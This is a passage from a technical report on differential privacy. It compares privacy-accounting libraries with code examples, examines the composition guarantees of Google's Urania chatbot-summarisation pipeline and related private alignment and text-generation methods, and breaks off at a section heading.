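According to TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant* (2021), the Rényi accountant checks the neighboring relation less strictly, rejecting subsampling events under the wrong relation but accepting a Laplace event under any of the three.

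The two accountants also accept different events. The Rényi accountant accepts an event for a stage known only by its zCDP parameter, and another for running a stage a random number of times and keeping the best output. A provider can use the second event to log retries if it draws the number of runs from a supported distribution. The PLD accountant accepts neither event, but it does accept whole-number Laplace noise, which the Rényi accountant rejects. A provider who publishes whole-number group sizes therefore has to use the PLD accountant or log only the epsilon.

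### The four-stage ledger in dp-accounting

The example pipeline has four stages that count towards the total, with an epsilon of 0.25 each. In dp-accounting they look like this:

```python
import dp_accounting

ledger = dp_accounting.pld.PLDAccountant()
for stage in ["centres", "sizes", "flagged", "keywords"]:
    ledger.compose(dp_accounting.EpsilonDeltaDpEvent(0.25, 0))

ledger.get_epsilon(1e-6)   # about 0.99999
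ledger.get_delta(0.5)      # about 0.039
```

Each `compose` call convolves another two-point distribution into the total. `get_epsilon` returns the optimal total epsilon, which is almost 1 because all four stages often reach their maximum loss together. `get_delta` returns the delta needed to claim an epsilon of half the sum of the stages' epsilons.

A provider who wants a pure guarantee should add the four epsilons, which is simpler and exact, rather than use this accountant to compute epsilon at a delta of zero. The software cuts off very unlikely losses and treats them as infinite, and the 2020 code returns infinity whenever their total probability exceeds the requested delta.

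The answer also depends on the event and the accountant. These are the totals at a delta of one in a million when the provider logs the same event four times:

| Event | PLD accountant | Rényi accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Bare, with epsilon 0.25 and delta 0 | 0.99999 | 1.0035 |
| Laplace, with noise ratio 4 | 0.99998 | 1.0030 |
| Exponential mechanism, with epsilon 0.25 | 0.99999 | 1.0058 |

Every Rényi total is above the sum because the highest order the Rényi accountant tracks by default is 1,024, where the conversion to epsilon still adds about 0.006. At a delta of zero, it returns infinity for any stage with a nonzero loss. Neither accountant caps its total at the sum, so the caller has to take the smaller of the total and the sum.

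For forty exponential mechanisms at 0.25 each, the Rényi accountant gives a total of 4.01, compared with 7.76 from the PLD accountant and 10 from simple addition, because it uses the narrower range of these mechanisms' privacy losses. Google describes PLD accounting as generally tight and Rényi accounting as faster but not tight in general, yet here the Rényi bound is tighter. A provider with many exponential mechanisms should run both accountants and report the lower total, since each gives a valid bound.

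The provider should also log each run as a separate event, as the loop does. In the July 2026 code, the PLD accountant ignores the repeat count for randomised response, and the Rényi accountant ignores it for the exponential mechanism. In these cases, composing an event with a count of 40 adds the loss of only one run.

### Libraries that add the epsilons

IBM's diffprivlib, a Python library of private statistics and machine learning models, comes with a class named `BudgetAccountant`. Its user can set a ceiling, and the software raises an error before a stage would exceed it:

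```python
import diffprivlib

ledger = diffprivlib.BudgetAccountant(epsilon=1.0, delta=0)
for stage in range(4):
    ledger.spend(0.25, 0)

ledger.total()         # (epsilon=1.0, delta=0)
ledger.spend(0.1, 0)   # raises BudgetError
```

The total is exactly 1 because the accountant returns the sum of the stages' epsilons when its `slack` parameter is zero, which is the default. Slack is an extra amount of delta that the accountant may use to lower epsilon. After two stages, `remaining(2)` would return 0.25, the epsilon still available to each of two further stages.

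With positive slack, the code in IBM (2020) computes the sum and both closed forms of Kairouz and colleagues, and returns the smallest. It always adds the slack to the reported delta, even when the sum is the smallest. For example, four stages with epsilon 0.25 each and a slack of 10^−6 give a total of (1.0, 10^−6), which is a weaker guarantee than the (1.0, 0) that holds without slack, so the right setting for a short pipeline is zero.

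Slack starts to lower the total epsilon when there are more stages. An example in IBM's diffprivlib documentation has twenty queries at epsilon 0.05 each and a slack of 0.001, for which the accountant returns 0.76 instead of 1. The PLD accountant in dp-accounting would return the optimal total at the same delta, 0.50, so diffprivlib's closed-form formula achieves about half of the possible reduction.

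IBM also includes an example in which two queries, each with an epsilon of 0.25, read different halves of a dataset. The accountant reports 0.5, but the true guarantee is 0.25 under add-or-remove adjacency because the halves are disjoint. The accountant receives only the two epsilons, not which records each query read.

The choice of slack also affects whether an analyst can validly choose epsilons during the analysis. With zero slack, the accountant is a valid privacy filter. With positive slack, it enforces the ceiling using the kind of formula that Rogers and colleagues showed can fail when epsilons are chosen this way. The software allows this with either setting.

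PipelineDP, a framework for private statistics on large datasets, starts from the total instead. The user gives its `NaiveBudgetAccountant` a total epsilon and delta, and each mechanism requests a share with an optional weight. After all the requests, the accountant divides the total according to the weights. In the developers' example, the total epsilon is 1, so a Laplace mechanism with weight 1 gets 0.25 and a Gaussian mechanism with weight 3 gets 0.75. The Gaussian mechanism gets all of the delta because Laplace noise doesn't need any. With the same total, four Laplace stages with equal weights would each get an epsilon of 0.25.

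This design makes it impossible to exceed the privacy budget, but every epsilon must be set before the first stage runs. The first release supported only basic composition. In an undated design discussion on GitHub, the developers describe a PLD version that they had written but not yet fully connected, because it returned an amount of noise where the rest of the framework required an epsilon and a delta.

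DPSQL+, a tool for running private SQL queries, also has an accountant that adds up privacy losses, `BasicAccountant`. DPSQL+'s *Accountant* describes it as "mainly for testing and debugging purposes" and recommends `RenyiAccountant` for production because it gives tighter guarantees at a similar speed. That advice suits a service that answers hundreds of small queries, but it would be wrong for four pure stages if the accountant knew only their epsilons. `RenyiAccountant` tracks a zCDP parameter, and no conversion from that parameter alone could bring the total below 2.25.

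The comparison in DPSQL+ marks the Rényi accountant as suitable when users choose privacy parameters after seeing earlier results, and the PLD accountant as unsuitable. In dp-accounting, Google notes that later queries may depend on earlier results, which is a weaker form of adaptivity. Its accountants cannot detect whether a later epsilon also depended on those results.

### OpenDP

Most of these accountants use the privacy loss they are given without checking it. OpenDP, a library that grew out of a Harvard-led project, calculates the loss itself for stages built from its own components. Its design proposal, *A Programming Framework for OpenDP* (Gaboardi, Hay and Vadhan, 2020), describes a measurement as an object with an input data type, a privacy loss and a function. Joining two measurements adds their privacy losses in one line of code. The library multiplies a measurement's loss by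 the stability of any transformation that comes before it, as PINQ does.

OpenDP has three tools for running several stages on the same data, which OpenDP's *Combinators* distinguishes by what the analyst must fix in advance:

- `make_composition` takes a complete list of stages.
- `make_adaptive_composition` takes a list of privacy losses, and the analyst chooses the queries one at a time.
- `make_fully_adaptive_composition` takes neither, so the analyst chooses both the queries and their losses along the way.

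Under pure differential privacy, all three add the losses. In the example in OpenDP's *Adaptive Composition*, the analyst declares losses of 2 and 1 and gets a total of 3 before running anything. In OpenDP's *Fully Adaptive Composition and Odometers*, the analyst declares no losses and submits two queries, a sum of values between 0 and 10 with Laplace noise of scale 5 and a count with noise of scale 1. The odometer calculates losses of 2 and 1 from the noise scales and the bounds, and reports a running total of 3.

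The odometer computes the loss for a given distance between datasets. The example uses a distance of 1, meaning one added or removed record. At a distance of 2, the loss would be 6. A provider can set the distance to 2 to cover a replaced record, or a person who owns two conversations, without a separate conversion.

An odometer reports the privacy loss but does not limit it. To enforce a limit, the analyst wraps the odometer in a filter, and the code in OpenDP's *Privacy Filters* sets that limit at 2. Two counts, each at an epsilon of 1, succeed, and a third fails with an error stating that a pending loss of 3 would exceed the budget of 2. The filter refuses a stage as the ledger does, but it holds both the data and the budget in the same object, so an analyst who has only that object cannot run a stage without counting its loss against the budget.

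OpenDP 0.14 introduced odometers and filters, along with written privacy proofs for the library's compositors. It also lets an analyst name an identifier column as the privacy unit and limit how many records each person contributes. By 2026 the project had reached version 0.15.0, and OpenDP warns users of that version that it has both known and unknown issues.

OpenDP can also account for stages that need a delta. In one of its examples, a ledger accepts one stage with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of one in a million, and another with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero. When stages stay open, the library lets an analyst switch freely between them under pure differential privacy. Under approximate zCDP and approximate Rényi privacy, it locks earlier stages when a new query arrives, because the developers have no proof that switching is safe.

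### Microsoft's prv_accountant

Microsoft's *Privacy Random Variable (PRV) Accountant* implements a 2021 algorithm by Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz that composes privacy loss distributions numerically. It returns a lower bound, an estimate and an upper bound for epsilon, and the user sets the acceptable error. The package, `prv_accountant`, can combine different mechanisms. If the user knows only a stage's privacy guarantee, they can enter the stage as `PureDPMechanism(epsilon)` or `ApproximateDPMechanism(epsilon, delta)`.

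The upper bound is the figure to publish, so the error setting matters for short pipelines. Microsoft's sample code allows an error of 0.1. For four stages at 0.25 each, optimal composition lowers the total by only 0.00001, so with that setting the upper bound can easily exceed the plain sum. As with dp-accounting, the provider should report the sum if it is smaller.

### Tools for private training

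Several popular accountants are designed for training models with differential privacy. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can change the model at every step and adds Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no finite pure epsilon, so these tools report both epsilon and delta, and their results can't be added directly to a sum of pure epsilons.

Opacus, which trains models written in PyTorch, is the most established of these libraries. pepy.tech's *opacus* page lists version 1.6.0, from May 2026, and about 4.9 million downloads. Opacus's accountants accept a noise level and a sampling rate, but not a list of pure epsilons.

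JAX Privacy, from Google DeepMind, creates its accountants by calling dp-accounting. *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.accountants* (2025) states in its opening line that their purpose is to bound epsilon for DP-SGD, and the code always uses the add-or-remove relation. According to the same source, grid steps below 0.00001 can make the calculation slower and less accurate.

Flower is a framework for federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only model updates. Its *PrivacyAccountant* composes only Gaussian events, but its `would_exceed` method tests a planned release against an epsilon limit. Flower's *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* defines neighbouring datasets by client, so the protected unit is all the data one phone or hospital holds.

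A provider might need one of these tools if it fine-tunes its summarising model on the same conversations that it clusters. It could add the epsilon and delta from the training tool to the ledger. With a training guarantee of (2, 10^−6), the pipeline's total would be (3, 10^−6). It could get a tighter total by logging the training run in dp-accounting alongside the four pure stages. DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting* (2026) contains functions that produce suitable events.

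### The libraries compared

| Accountant | Input for each stage | Theorem | Unequal epsilons | Epsilons chosen along the way | Budget enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dp-accounting, PLD | Named mechanism, or epsilon and delta | Numerical convolution, optimal for bare epsilons | Yes | No general guarantee | None |
| dp-accounting, Rényi | Named mechanism, or epsilon and delta | Adds Rényi losses, then converts | Yes | Needs a separate filter | None |
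| diffprivlib, zero slack | Epsilon and delta | Sum | Yes | Valid | Error at the ceiling |
| diffprivlib, positive slack | Epsilon and delta | Smallest of the sum and two closed forms | Yes | No guarantee | Error at the ceiling |
| PipelineDP, naive | Mechanism type and weight | Sum | Yes, through weights | Not possible | Divides a fixed total |
| DPSQL+, basic | SQL aggregations and their privacy parameters | Sum | Yes | Valid | Checks before a query |
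| OpenDP, pure | Measurement built in the library | Sum | Yes | Valid, with an odometer or filter | Filter refuses the query |
| prv_accountant | Named mechanism, or epsilon and delta | Numerical convolution with error bounds | Yes | No general guarantee | None |

For the four-stage pipeline, diffprivlib with zero slack or an OpenDP filter is enough, and both enforce the budget. The numerical accountants become worthwhile at around twenty small stages, or when the pipeline includes a Gaussian stage.

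### Whether the reported epsilons are true

No accountant in the table checks whether a stage's epsilon is correct. If an engineer logs `EpsilonDeltaDpEvent(0.25, 0)` for a summarising step that copies raw conversations into its output, dp-accounting will return the same 0.99999. The package has an event for non-private operations, which makes the total infinite, but someone has to realise that the step is non-private and choose that event.

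Engineers can just as easily get the privacy unit wrong. Events in dp-accounting have no field for it, and neither does the `spend` method in diffprivlib, so neither library prevents an engineer from adding a per-conversation epsilon to a per-person one. The built-in statistics in diffprivlib record their own epsilon with the accountant, which removes one source of error, but for a stage outside the library, the accountant uses whatever epsilon the engineer enters.

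OpenDP goes furthest towards closing this gap. Gaboardi and colleagues wanted the library to construct only measurements with a mathematical proof, either checked by a person or computer or derived automatically from the measurement's parts. This works for counts and sums, but a clustering algorithm from a research paper may have no equivalent in the library. Users can wrap their own function with `make_user_measurement`, but OpenDP then uses whatever privacy loss they declare.

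An engineer can record the correct epsilon under the wrong mechanism and report a total that is too low. Suppose the provider picks one top keyword in each of forty rounds, using OpenDP's `make_noisy_max` with an epsilon of 0.25 per round. Under pure differential privacy, OpenDP runs permute-and-flip, which has the same loss distribution as Laplace noise and lacks the exponential mechanism's narrower range. Google's package has a separate event for permute-and-flip, and with that event the Rényi accountant computes a total of 7.75 at a delta of one in a million. An engineer who logs the forty rounds as exponential mechanisms instead would report 4.01. This mistake is easy to make because both methods pick a high-scoring option.

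## Experiments on pipelines with a fixed number of private stages

Urania, the Google Research system whose steps the earlier examples follow, runs the same private stages whatever the conversations contain, so a provider knows the total epsilon before processing any of them. Experiments with Urania and similar pipelines show how useful the output is at a given total epsilon and how designers divide that total among the stages.

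### Urania's theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that Urania's summaries satisfy differential privacy with

ε = ε_c + ε_hist + ε_size and δ = δ_c,

where ε_c and δ_c belong to the clustering stage, ε_hist to the keyword counts and ε_size to the cluster sizes.

The privacy losses of the three stages add up under basic composition because all three stages use the same conversations. The size and keyword stages also depend on the noisy cluster centres, but their guarantees hold whatever those centres are.

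Parallel composition applies inside the keyword stage. Urania builds one noisy histogram per cluster, and the clusters are disjoint, so the total privacy loss for all the histograms is ε_hist. In the largest private run, with about 3,700 clusters and an ε_hist of 5, adding the histograms' epsilons would give about 18,500 instead of 5.

Everything after the noisy counts is post-processing. Urania drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold, picks the top keywords and has a language model write a summary from them. Liu and colleagues also group about 4,000 finished summaries under some 70 broader topics.

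The size and keyword stages add integer-valued Laplace noise and satisfy pure differential privacy. The clustering stage uses an algorithm from Google's open-source library and contributes the only delta in the sum, δ_c. Later stages cannot undo what the cluster centres reveal in the rare cases that δ_c allows, so the whole pipeline is only approximately differentially private.

The theorem takes the list of permitted keywords as given, so building the list from the private conversations adds its own privacy loss. Liu and colleagues tried two such lists, one built from a noisy word-frequency score and one from a language model's suggestions. They also tried a public list from WildChat, a separate collection of conversations, and a hybrid that adds private keywords to the public list. The private and hybrid lists include only keywords that enough conversations share. Partition selection, the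 method that enforces this, has its own delta, which must also be included in the total.

### A gap in the keyword step

Choosing keywords takes one language model call per conversation, so Urania limits the number of calls by drawing a random sample of up to m conversations from each cluster. The model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise of scale 5/ε_hist to every keyword count. The proof relies on one conversation changing at most five counts, which is true if the sample contains the whole cluster. In a larger cluster, a new conversation can push another one out of the sample. Up to five counts then go down and up to five others go up, so up to ten counts can change.

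Liu and colleagues do not discuss this case, and the following derivation is original to this report. Suppose a cluster has n ≥ m conversations and one more joins it.

1. The new conversation enters the sample with probability q = m/(n + 1). Otherwise the sample has the same distribution as before.
2. If it enters, we can match each possible old sample with a new one that differs by a single exchange. Ten counts then change by 1.
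3. The noise limits the likelihood ratio to e^(ε_hist) for five changes, so for ten it can reach e^(2ε_hist).
4. Averaging over the two cases, the addition makes any output more likely by a factor of at most

1 − q + q × e^(2ε_hist).

The ratio in the other direction is never larger. The factor exceeds the claimed e^(ε_hist) exactly when q is above 1/(e^(ε_hist) + 1).

| ε_hist | Chance of being sampled above which the claim fails | Privacy loss when q is one third |
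|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 2.94 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.90 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.90 |

q is one third when 50 conversations are sampled from a cluster of 150. The loss is highest, close to 2ε_hist, when a cluster with exactly m conversations gains one more. In very large clusters the loss is well below ε_hist, but a guarantee has to cover every cluster size.

The noisy histogram reaches this bound if all the existing conversations share five keywords and the new one has five different keywords. Urania publishes only the top keywords, which hides most of the difference, but when the sample is large, the ratio is nearly as high for a list that contains the new conversation's keywords and none of the shared ones. Such a list is extremely unlikely, so the practical leak would probably be small. But the theorem uses a pure guarantee for this stage, and that guarantee has to hold for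 every output.

Google's publication page for the paper, listed as *Differentially Private Insights into AI Use* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), has no link to code, and the software may sample differently from the pseudocode. The pseudocode supports a total privacy loss of ε_c + 2ε_hist + ε_size.

The simplest fix is to include each conversation in the sample independently, with a fixed probability. Adding a conversation then doesn't displace another, so the factor is at most e^(ε_hist). A version of Urania in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* avoids the problem by counting keywords from every conversation. That takes little compute because this version matches words instead of calling a model.

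That version also removes another dependence on private data. In Urania's pseudocode, a cluster that is empty but passes the noisy size test gets random keywords, while a cluster with one conversation gets keywords from its noisy histogram. This is harmless if the software breaks ties between equal counts at random, because the top keywords of an all-zero histogram are then random too. If it uses a fixed order, such as alphabetical, the two cases differ even before the conversation's keywords are counted, and the proof would need an extra step.

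### What Liu and colleagues measured

The main experiment uses LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. The baseline is a simplified, non-private copy of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its chatbot Claude. The baseline clusters conversations without noise, and a model writes each summary from sampled conversations. Since both pipelines process the same conversations, Liu and colleagues can use the baseline's summaries as the reference.

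The paper's tables label each run only by ε_c and ε_hist. Every run also used an epsilon of 1 for cluster sizes, and the four main runs used another 1 to build the keyword list from private conversations. The "high privacy" run therefore has a total epsilon of 5, not the 3 obtained by adding ε_c and ε_hist.

| Run | ε_c | ε_hist | Total | Total with 2ε_hist | Topic overlap with baseline | Model judge prefers private summary |
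|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 22 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.078 | 64% |

Even the lowest total, 5, allows a likelihood ratio of 148, so an observer who starts at even odds could become 99.3% sure that a particular conversation was in the data. Tighter composition theorems don't help here. If all four stages were pure, optimal composition at a delta of one in a million would lower this total by about 0.000003.

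Topic overlap measures how many topics in the baseline's summaries also appear in the private ones. Without noise, Urania scores 0.907, so writing from keywords alone loses few topics. Almost all of the drop to 0.078 comes from the noise. The number of clusters also falls, from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the clustering algorithm, which finds fewer usable centres as epsilon shrinks and places some of them far from any conversation. The size stage had the same epsilon throughout and the keyword stage cannot remove clusters, which supports their explanation.

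The first reduction in the privacy budget, which lowers ε_c from 10 to 8 and ε_hist from 5 to 4, cuts the number of summaries by 11% but topic overlap by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering loses certain kinds of conversation first, though they can't identify which from their evaluation.

The model judges' preferences show no such decline. They prefer the private summary in 62–70% of comparisons, with no consistent relationship to epsilon. When the judges scored summaries individually from 1 to 5, both pipelines averaged below 1.4, so the comparisons were mostly between two poor descriptions. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The baseline assigns the conversation to Russian language support, and Urania assigns it to AI-powered applications and open source technology. Liu and colleagues think human judges might notice this loss of detail more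 than models do. The similarity between embeddings of private and baseline summaries was highest in the run with the most noise (0.774, compared with 0.759 without noise), so this measure does not reflect the lost topics either.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, reports that judges preferred the private summaries up to 70% of the time. That figure comes from the run with the hybrid keyword list, at a total epsilon of 14. The post also says epsilon limits the influence of "any single user's contributions", but the theorem protects one conversation. At a total epsilon of 5, the guarantee for a user with ten conversations has an epsilon of 50.

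### Later work with the same stages

Google has since used Urania on its own users' data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The analysis covers about 830 clusters, and the paper publishes a selection of their titles, the share of conversations with each of 21 features, comparisons between countries, and rankings of the artists and sports that people mentioned. The paper states that these results together satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of zero per conversation. The clustering guarantee in the original theorem has a nonzero delta, so this version needs a clustering stage that satisfies pure differential privacy.

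The authors also sorted some clusters by hand, keeping those that matched known social media trends. They read only the released titles and summaries, so the sorting was post-processing.

An epsilon of 0.04 is far below anything in the 2025 experiments. Spending all of it on the 21 yes-or-no features alone would require Laplace noise of scale 525 on each count, in clusters that average about 2,500 conversations. Most of the reduction probably comes from random sampling. If each conversation enters the analysis independently with probability r, and the stages applied to the sample have a total of ε, the guarantee for the full dataset is

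ln( 1 + r × (e^ε − 1) ),

provided nobody learns which conversations the sample contains. A total of 1 on the sample becomes 0.04 at a sampling rate of 2.4%. A total of 5 would need a rate of about one in 3,600. Tucker-Ray and colleagues state that they sampled in this way, but their accounting section gives neither the rate nor the epsilon of each stage, so a reader can't redo the sum.

Sampling mainly saves model calls. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (2026) compares mechanisms run on every record with the same mechanisms run on a random sample, at equal privacy for the full dataset. Sampling gave worse results for every mechanism and database, at almost every sampling rate from 1% to 99%. The mechanisms include a private version of Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method for k-means clustering.

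The formula also helps explain results from Chen and colleagues, who use Urania as a baseline for their system SHIP. They have a model answer 300 factual questions about a dataset using only each pipeline's output. On SynChat, a set of 10,000 synthetic conversations, accuracy with Urania's output rises from 3.3% at an epsilon of 1 to 23.3% at 10. On WildChat it stays between 6.0% and 7.3%. The WildChat runs use a 2% sample, so a stated epsilon of 1 allows 4.5 on the sample, and a stated 10 allows 13.9. Noise may therefore matter less there than the form of the output, since short cluster descriptions rarely contain the exact proportions needed to answer the questions. With SHIP, which was designed for such questions and releases a synthetic table instead of summaries, the model answers 53–63% of the WildChat questions correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reference annotations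 sort records into a three-level hierarchy, as SHIP does, which may favour it.

The paper's description of the Urania baseline may contain a privacy error. The model that writes the cluster descriptions receives the noisy keywords and "subsampled record summaries". If those summaries come from private records, the writing step is not post-processing and the baseline has no finite epsilon.

### Alignment pipelines

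Companies also train models on private data about what people prefer. In a typical dataset, each record holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a person chose as better. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, present DPPrefSyn, which turns such a dataset into synthetic preference data that developers can reuse without further privacy loss. Its private stages are:

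1. **Projection.** The software embeds each prompt with its preferred response and with its rejected one, and subtracts the two vectors. Private principal component analysis then finds a few directions that capture most of the variation in these differences, at a pure epsilon of ε₀.
2. **Clustering.** A private version of Lloyd's algorithm groups similar differences, and therefore similar tastes, at a pure epsilon of ε₁.
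3. **Reward training.** In each cluster, DP-SGD trains a small model to score responses, using the rest of the budget.

A language model then writes several responses to each public prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new preference pair. Using public prompts avoids a fourth private stage.

Gao and Yang add the epsilons across stages and use a numerical accountant for the many steps within reward training. Both earlier stages are pure, but reward training gives the total a delta above zero. At a total epsilon of 2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the synthetic data won 56.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o on a dialogue benchmark, compared with 37.0% for the same model trained on the real data.

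Reward training relies on parallel composition, since the clusters are disjoint and one preference pair affects only one reward model. The privacy loss is that of the smallest cluster, where each pair is used in training more often, and the software discards very small clusters to limit it. The argument is correct if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one pair. But Gao and Yang define neighbours as differing "by a single entry" and refer to modifying a data point. If that means replacing a pair, two reward models can change, because the new pair may belong to a different cluster.

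DPPrefSyn also uses cluster sizes to discard small clusters and to decide how often each reward model generates data. Both uses need noisy sizes, which can come from the clustering stage, if it releases them, or from a stage with its own epsilon.

Earlier work avoided dividing epsilon. In 2023, Wu and colleagues made reinforcement learning from human feedback private. Their pipeline fine-tuned a model on example answers, trained a reward model on preferences, and then optimised the model against that reward. Each stage had an epsilon of 4 and used a separate part of the data, so the total was 4 instead of 12. Gao and Yang object that the method works only with one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, while alignment methods keep changing.

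PROPS, a method from 2025, protects only the preference labels and works in stages. The model aligned in one stage helps label the data for the next. The model's labels add no privacy loss because they depend on private data only through a model that is already private. Human labels do add privacy loss. If each stage uses new comparisons, the total is the largest stage epsilon, but if a later stage uses a fresh noisy copy of an old label, the epsilons add up.

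### How designers divide the budget

| Pipeline | Private stages | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Urania, in the experiments of Liu and colleagues | Clustering, keyword counts, sizes, keyword list | Clustering gets twice as much as keyword counts, and the other two get 1 each |
| Urania-style baseline in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* | Clustering, sizes, keyword counts | 45%, 15% and 40% |
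| SHIP, from Chen and colleagues | Category discovery, synthetic table | Half each |
| DPPrefSyn, from Gao and Yang | Projection, clustering, reward training | Set amounts for the first two, the remainder for training |
| Private reinforcement learning from human feedback | Fine-tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning | 4 each, on separate data |

Urania does not test different splits of the same total epsilon. Every run gives clustering exactly twice as much as keyword counting, so the results cannot show whether a different ratio would preserve more topics. Cluster sizes and the keyword list together use a fixed epsilon of 2, which is a larger share of the total in the tightest run (2 of 5) than in the loosest (2 of 17).

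The size stage looks like it could use a smaller epsilon. Liu and colleagues aimed for about 150 conversations per cluster in the non-private baseline. With an epsilon of 0.2 instead of 1, the noise on a cluster's size would exceed 25 conversations less than 1% of the time. The remaining 0.8 could go to clustering, raising its epsilon from 2 to 2.8 in the run with the smallest total epsilon, without changing the total.

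Removing a stage may help more. With ε_c at 8 and ε_hist at 4, replacing the private word-frequency list with a public keyword list removes one private stage, which lowers the total ε from 14 to 13 and raises topic overlap from 0.461 to 0.514. A list that a language model built from private conversations had a higher overlap, 0.589, but it brings the total back to 14.

The Urania-style baseline in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* subdivides its budget further. Clustering takes three rounds, and each round splits its budget three to one between noisy sums and noisy counts. At a total epsilon of 1, the smallest of the baseline's eight releases has an epsilon of 0.0375. The paper also tests a single keyword histogram that uses the whole budget. A model judge rated the histogram's summaries higher for faithfulness (5.00 out of 5, against 3.67 for the staged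 pipeline) but lower for insight (3.00 against 4.00). Each score averages only three summaries, and the judge compared each summary with what its own pipeline had released, not with the original records.

SHIP has many more divisions because it builds a three-level hierarchy of categories for each attribute. With four attributes, that makes twelve steps, which share half the budget equally. Each step spends 90% of its share on discovering categories and 10% on checking them. Chen and colleagues use Gaussian noise and add zCDP parameters, so splitting a budget over twelve steps raises the noise by a factor of √12, about 3.5. With Laplace noise and added epsilons, the factor would be 12. The comparisons use total budgets of 1, 5 and 10, all split by the same formula.

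A designer can also divide the data instead of epsilon, as Wu and colleagues did. Suppose three stages each need an average over N records, with a total epsilon of 4. If each stage uses a separate third of the records at an epsilon of 4, the noise on its average is as large as if it used all the records at an epsilon of 4/3. But the sampling error is 1.7 times as large, because each stage has fewer records. With Gaussian noise and zCDP, using all the records at every stage also reduces the noise by a factor of 1.7 compared with dividing them. Dividing the data is therefore worse for simple statistics, unless the stages need different kinds of records anyway, as fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences do.

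## Experiments on retrieval, text generation and agents, where private steps multiply

Urania runs a handful of private stages, no matter how many conversations it summarises. A system that writes text directly from private documents may need a private step for every word, and a service that answers questions repeats those steps for every question. The epsilons still add, so the total depends on how many of these steps can involve the same record.

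### Text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, T, and samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score.

Suppose that switching to a neighbouring dataset can shift any score by at most Δ. Ordinary sampling is then an exponential mechanism with an epsilon of at most 2Δ/T. The 2 appears because the shift can change both a token's own weight and the total weight of the vocabulary. Each token depends on the ones before it, which basic composition allows, so an answer of L tokens has

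ε ≤ 2LΔ/T.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, prove both bounds. They also sampled 250 answers per setting from GPT-2, a small older model, with neighbouring versions of a security incident database in the prompt. Their estimated privacy loss generally fell as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2. This is weak evidence of a guarantee, because they assume a Δ without enforcing it, and 250 samples rarely include outputs with a probability well below one in 250, which a pure guarantee must also cover.

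A designer can enforce Δ by clipping the scores to a fixed range. Suppose a model paraphrases one private message and the range has width 10. Replacing the message could move a score across the whole range, so Δ is 10. At a temperature of 1, the privacy loss is 20 per token and 2,000 for a 100-token paraphrase. Keeping the total to 10 limits the loss to 0.1 per token, which requires a temperature of 200. The highest-scoring token is then at most about 5% more likely than the lowest-scoring one, and the output is close to a random string of words.

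*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) applies this bound to paraphrases meant to hide who wrote a document. The experiments used temperatures between 0.75 and 2, where the total epsilon for a 100-token paraphrase would be at least 1,000 with the same clipping range. They measured privacy by how well an attacker could name the author, not by epsilon. With ChatGPT, paraphrased film reviews kept their sentiment perfectly. An attacker trained on the original reviews scored 54% lower at picking the author out of ten, but one trained on paraphrases scored only 10% lower. Any protection here comes from the rewording, since an epsilon of 1,000 or more guarantees almost nothing.

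Text generation becomes more practical when many documents contribute to each token. Agreement between documents raises a token's score, while the most that one document can change stays the same. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, built a question-answering system on this principle. For each question:

1. An exponential mechanism picks a relevance threshold that roughly a chosen number of documents pass.
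2. The model reads each of these documents separately and scores the possible next tokens. The software clips each document's scores to between −C and C.
3. The software adds up the clipped scores, adds a weighted score from the model without any private documents, and samples a token with the exponential mechanism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the answer is complete.

If the threshold adds a privacy loss of ε_thr and each token adds ε_tok, an answer of L tokens has a total loss of ε_thr + L × ε_tok. A designer with a fixed total therefore has to subtract ε_thr and divide the rest by the length of the longest answer the system may give. With a total of 10 and a maximum of 100 tokens, each token gets less than 0.1.

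If n documents all give one token the score C and every other token −C, an epsilon of 0.1 makes that token e^(0.1n) times as likely as any other. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the right token needs about 108 documents to reach a probability of 50% and about 177 to reach 99.9%. The model's scores without private documents lower these numbers by favouring plausible tokens.

Grislain's experiment found a similar scale. The corpus held about 5,000 synthetic medical records about invented diseases, so the model could not already know the answers. At an epsilon of about 5 and a delta of 10^−3 per answer, accuracy became reasonable once at least 100 records contained a similar piece of information. Grislain recommends short answers, since every token adds to the total privacy loss.

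A small delta also helps most when answers are long. A hundred exponential mechanisms, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a total pure loss of 10. Because each mechanism's losses fall in a narrow range, the total zCDP parameter is 0.125, which converts to an epsilon of 2.75 at a delta of one in a million. Grislain's software passes the pure losses to Google's dp-accounting, so the reported guarantee has a delta.

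### Retrieval with a separate budget for each answer

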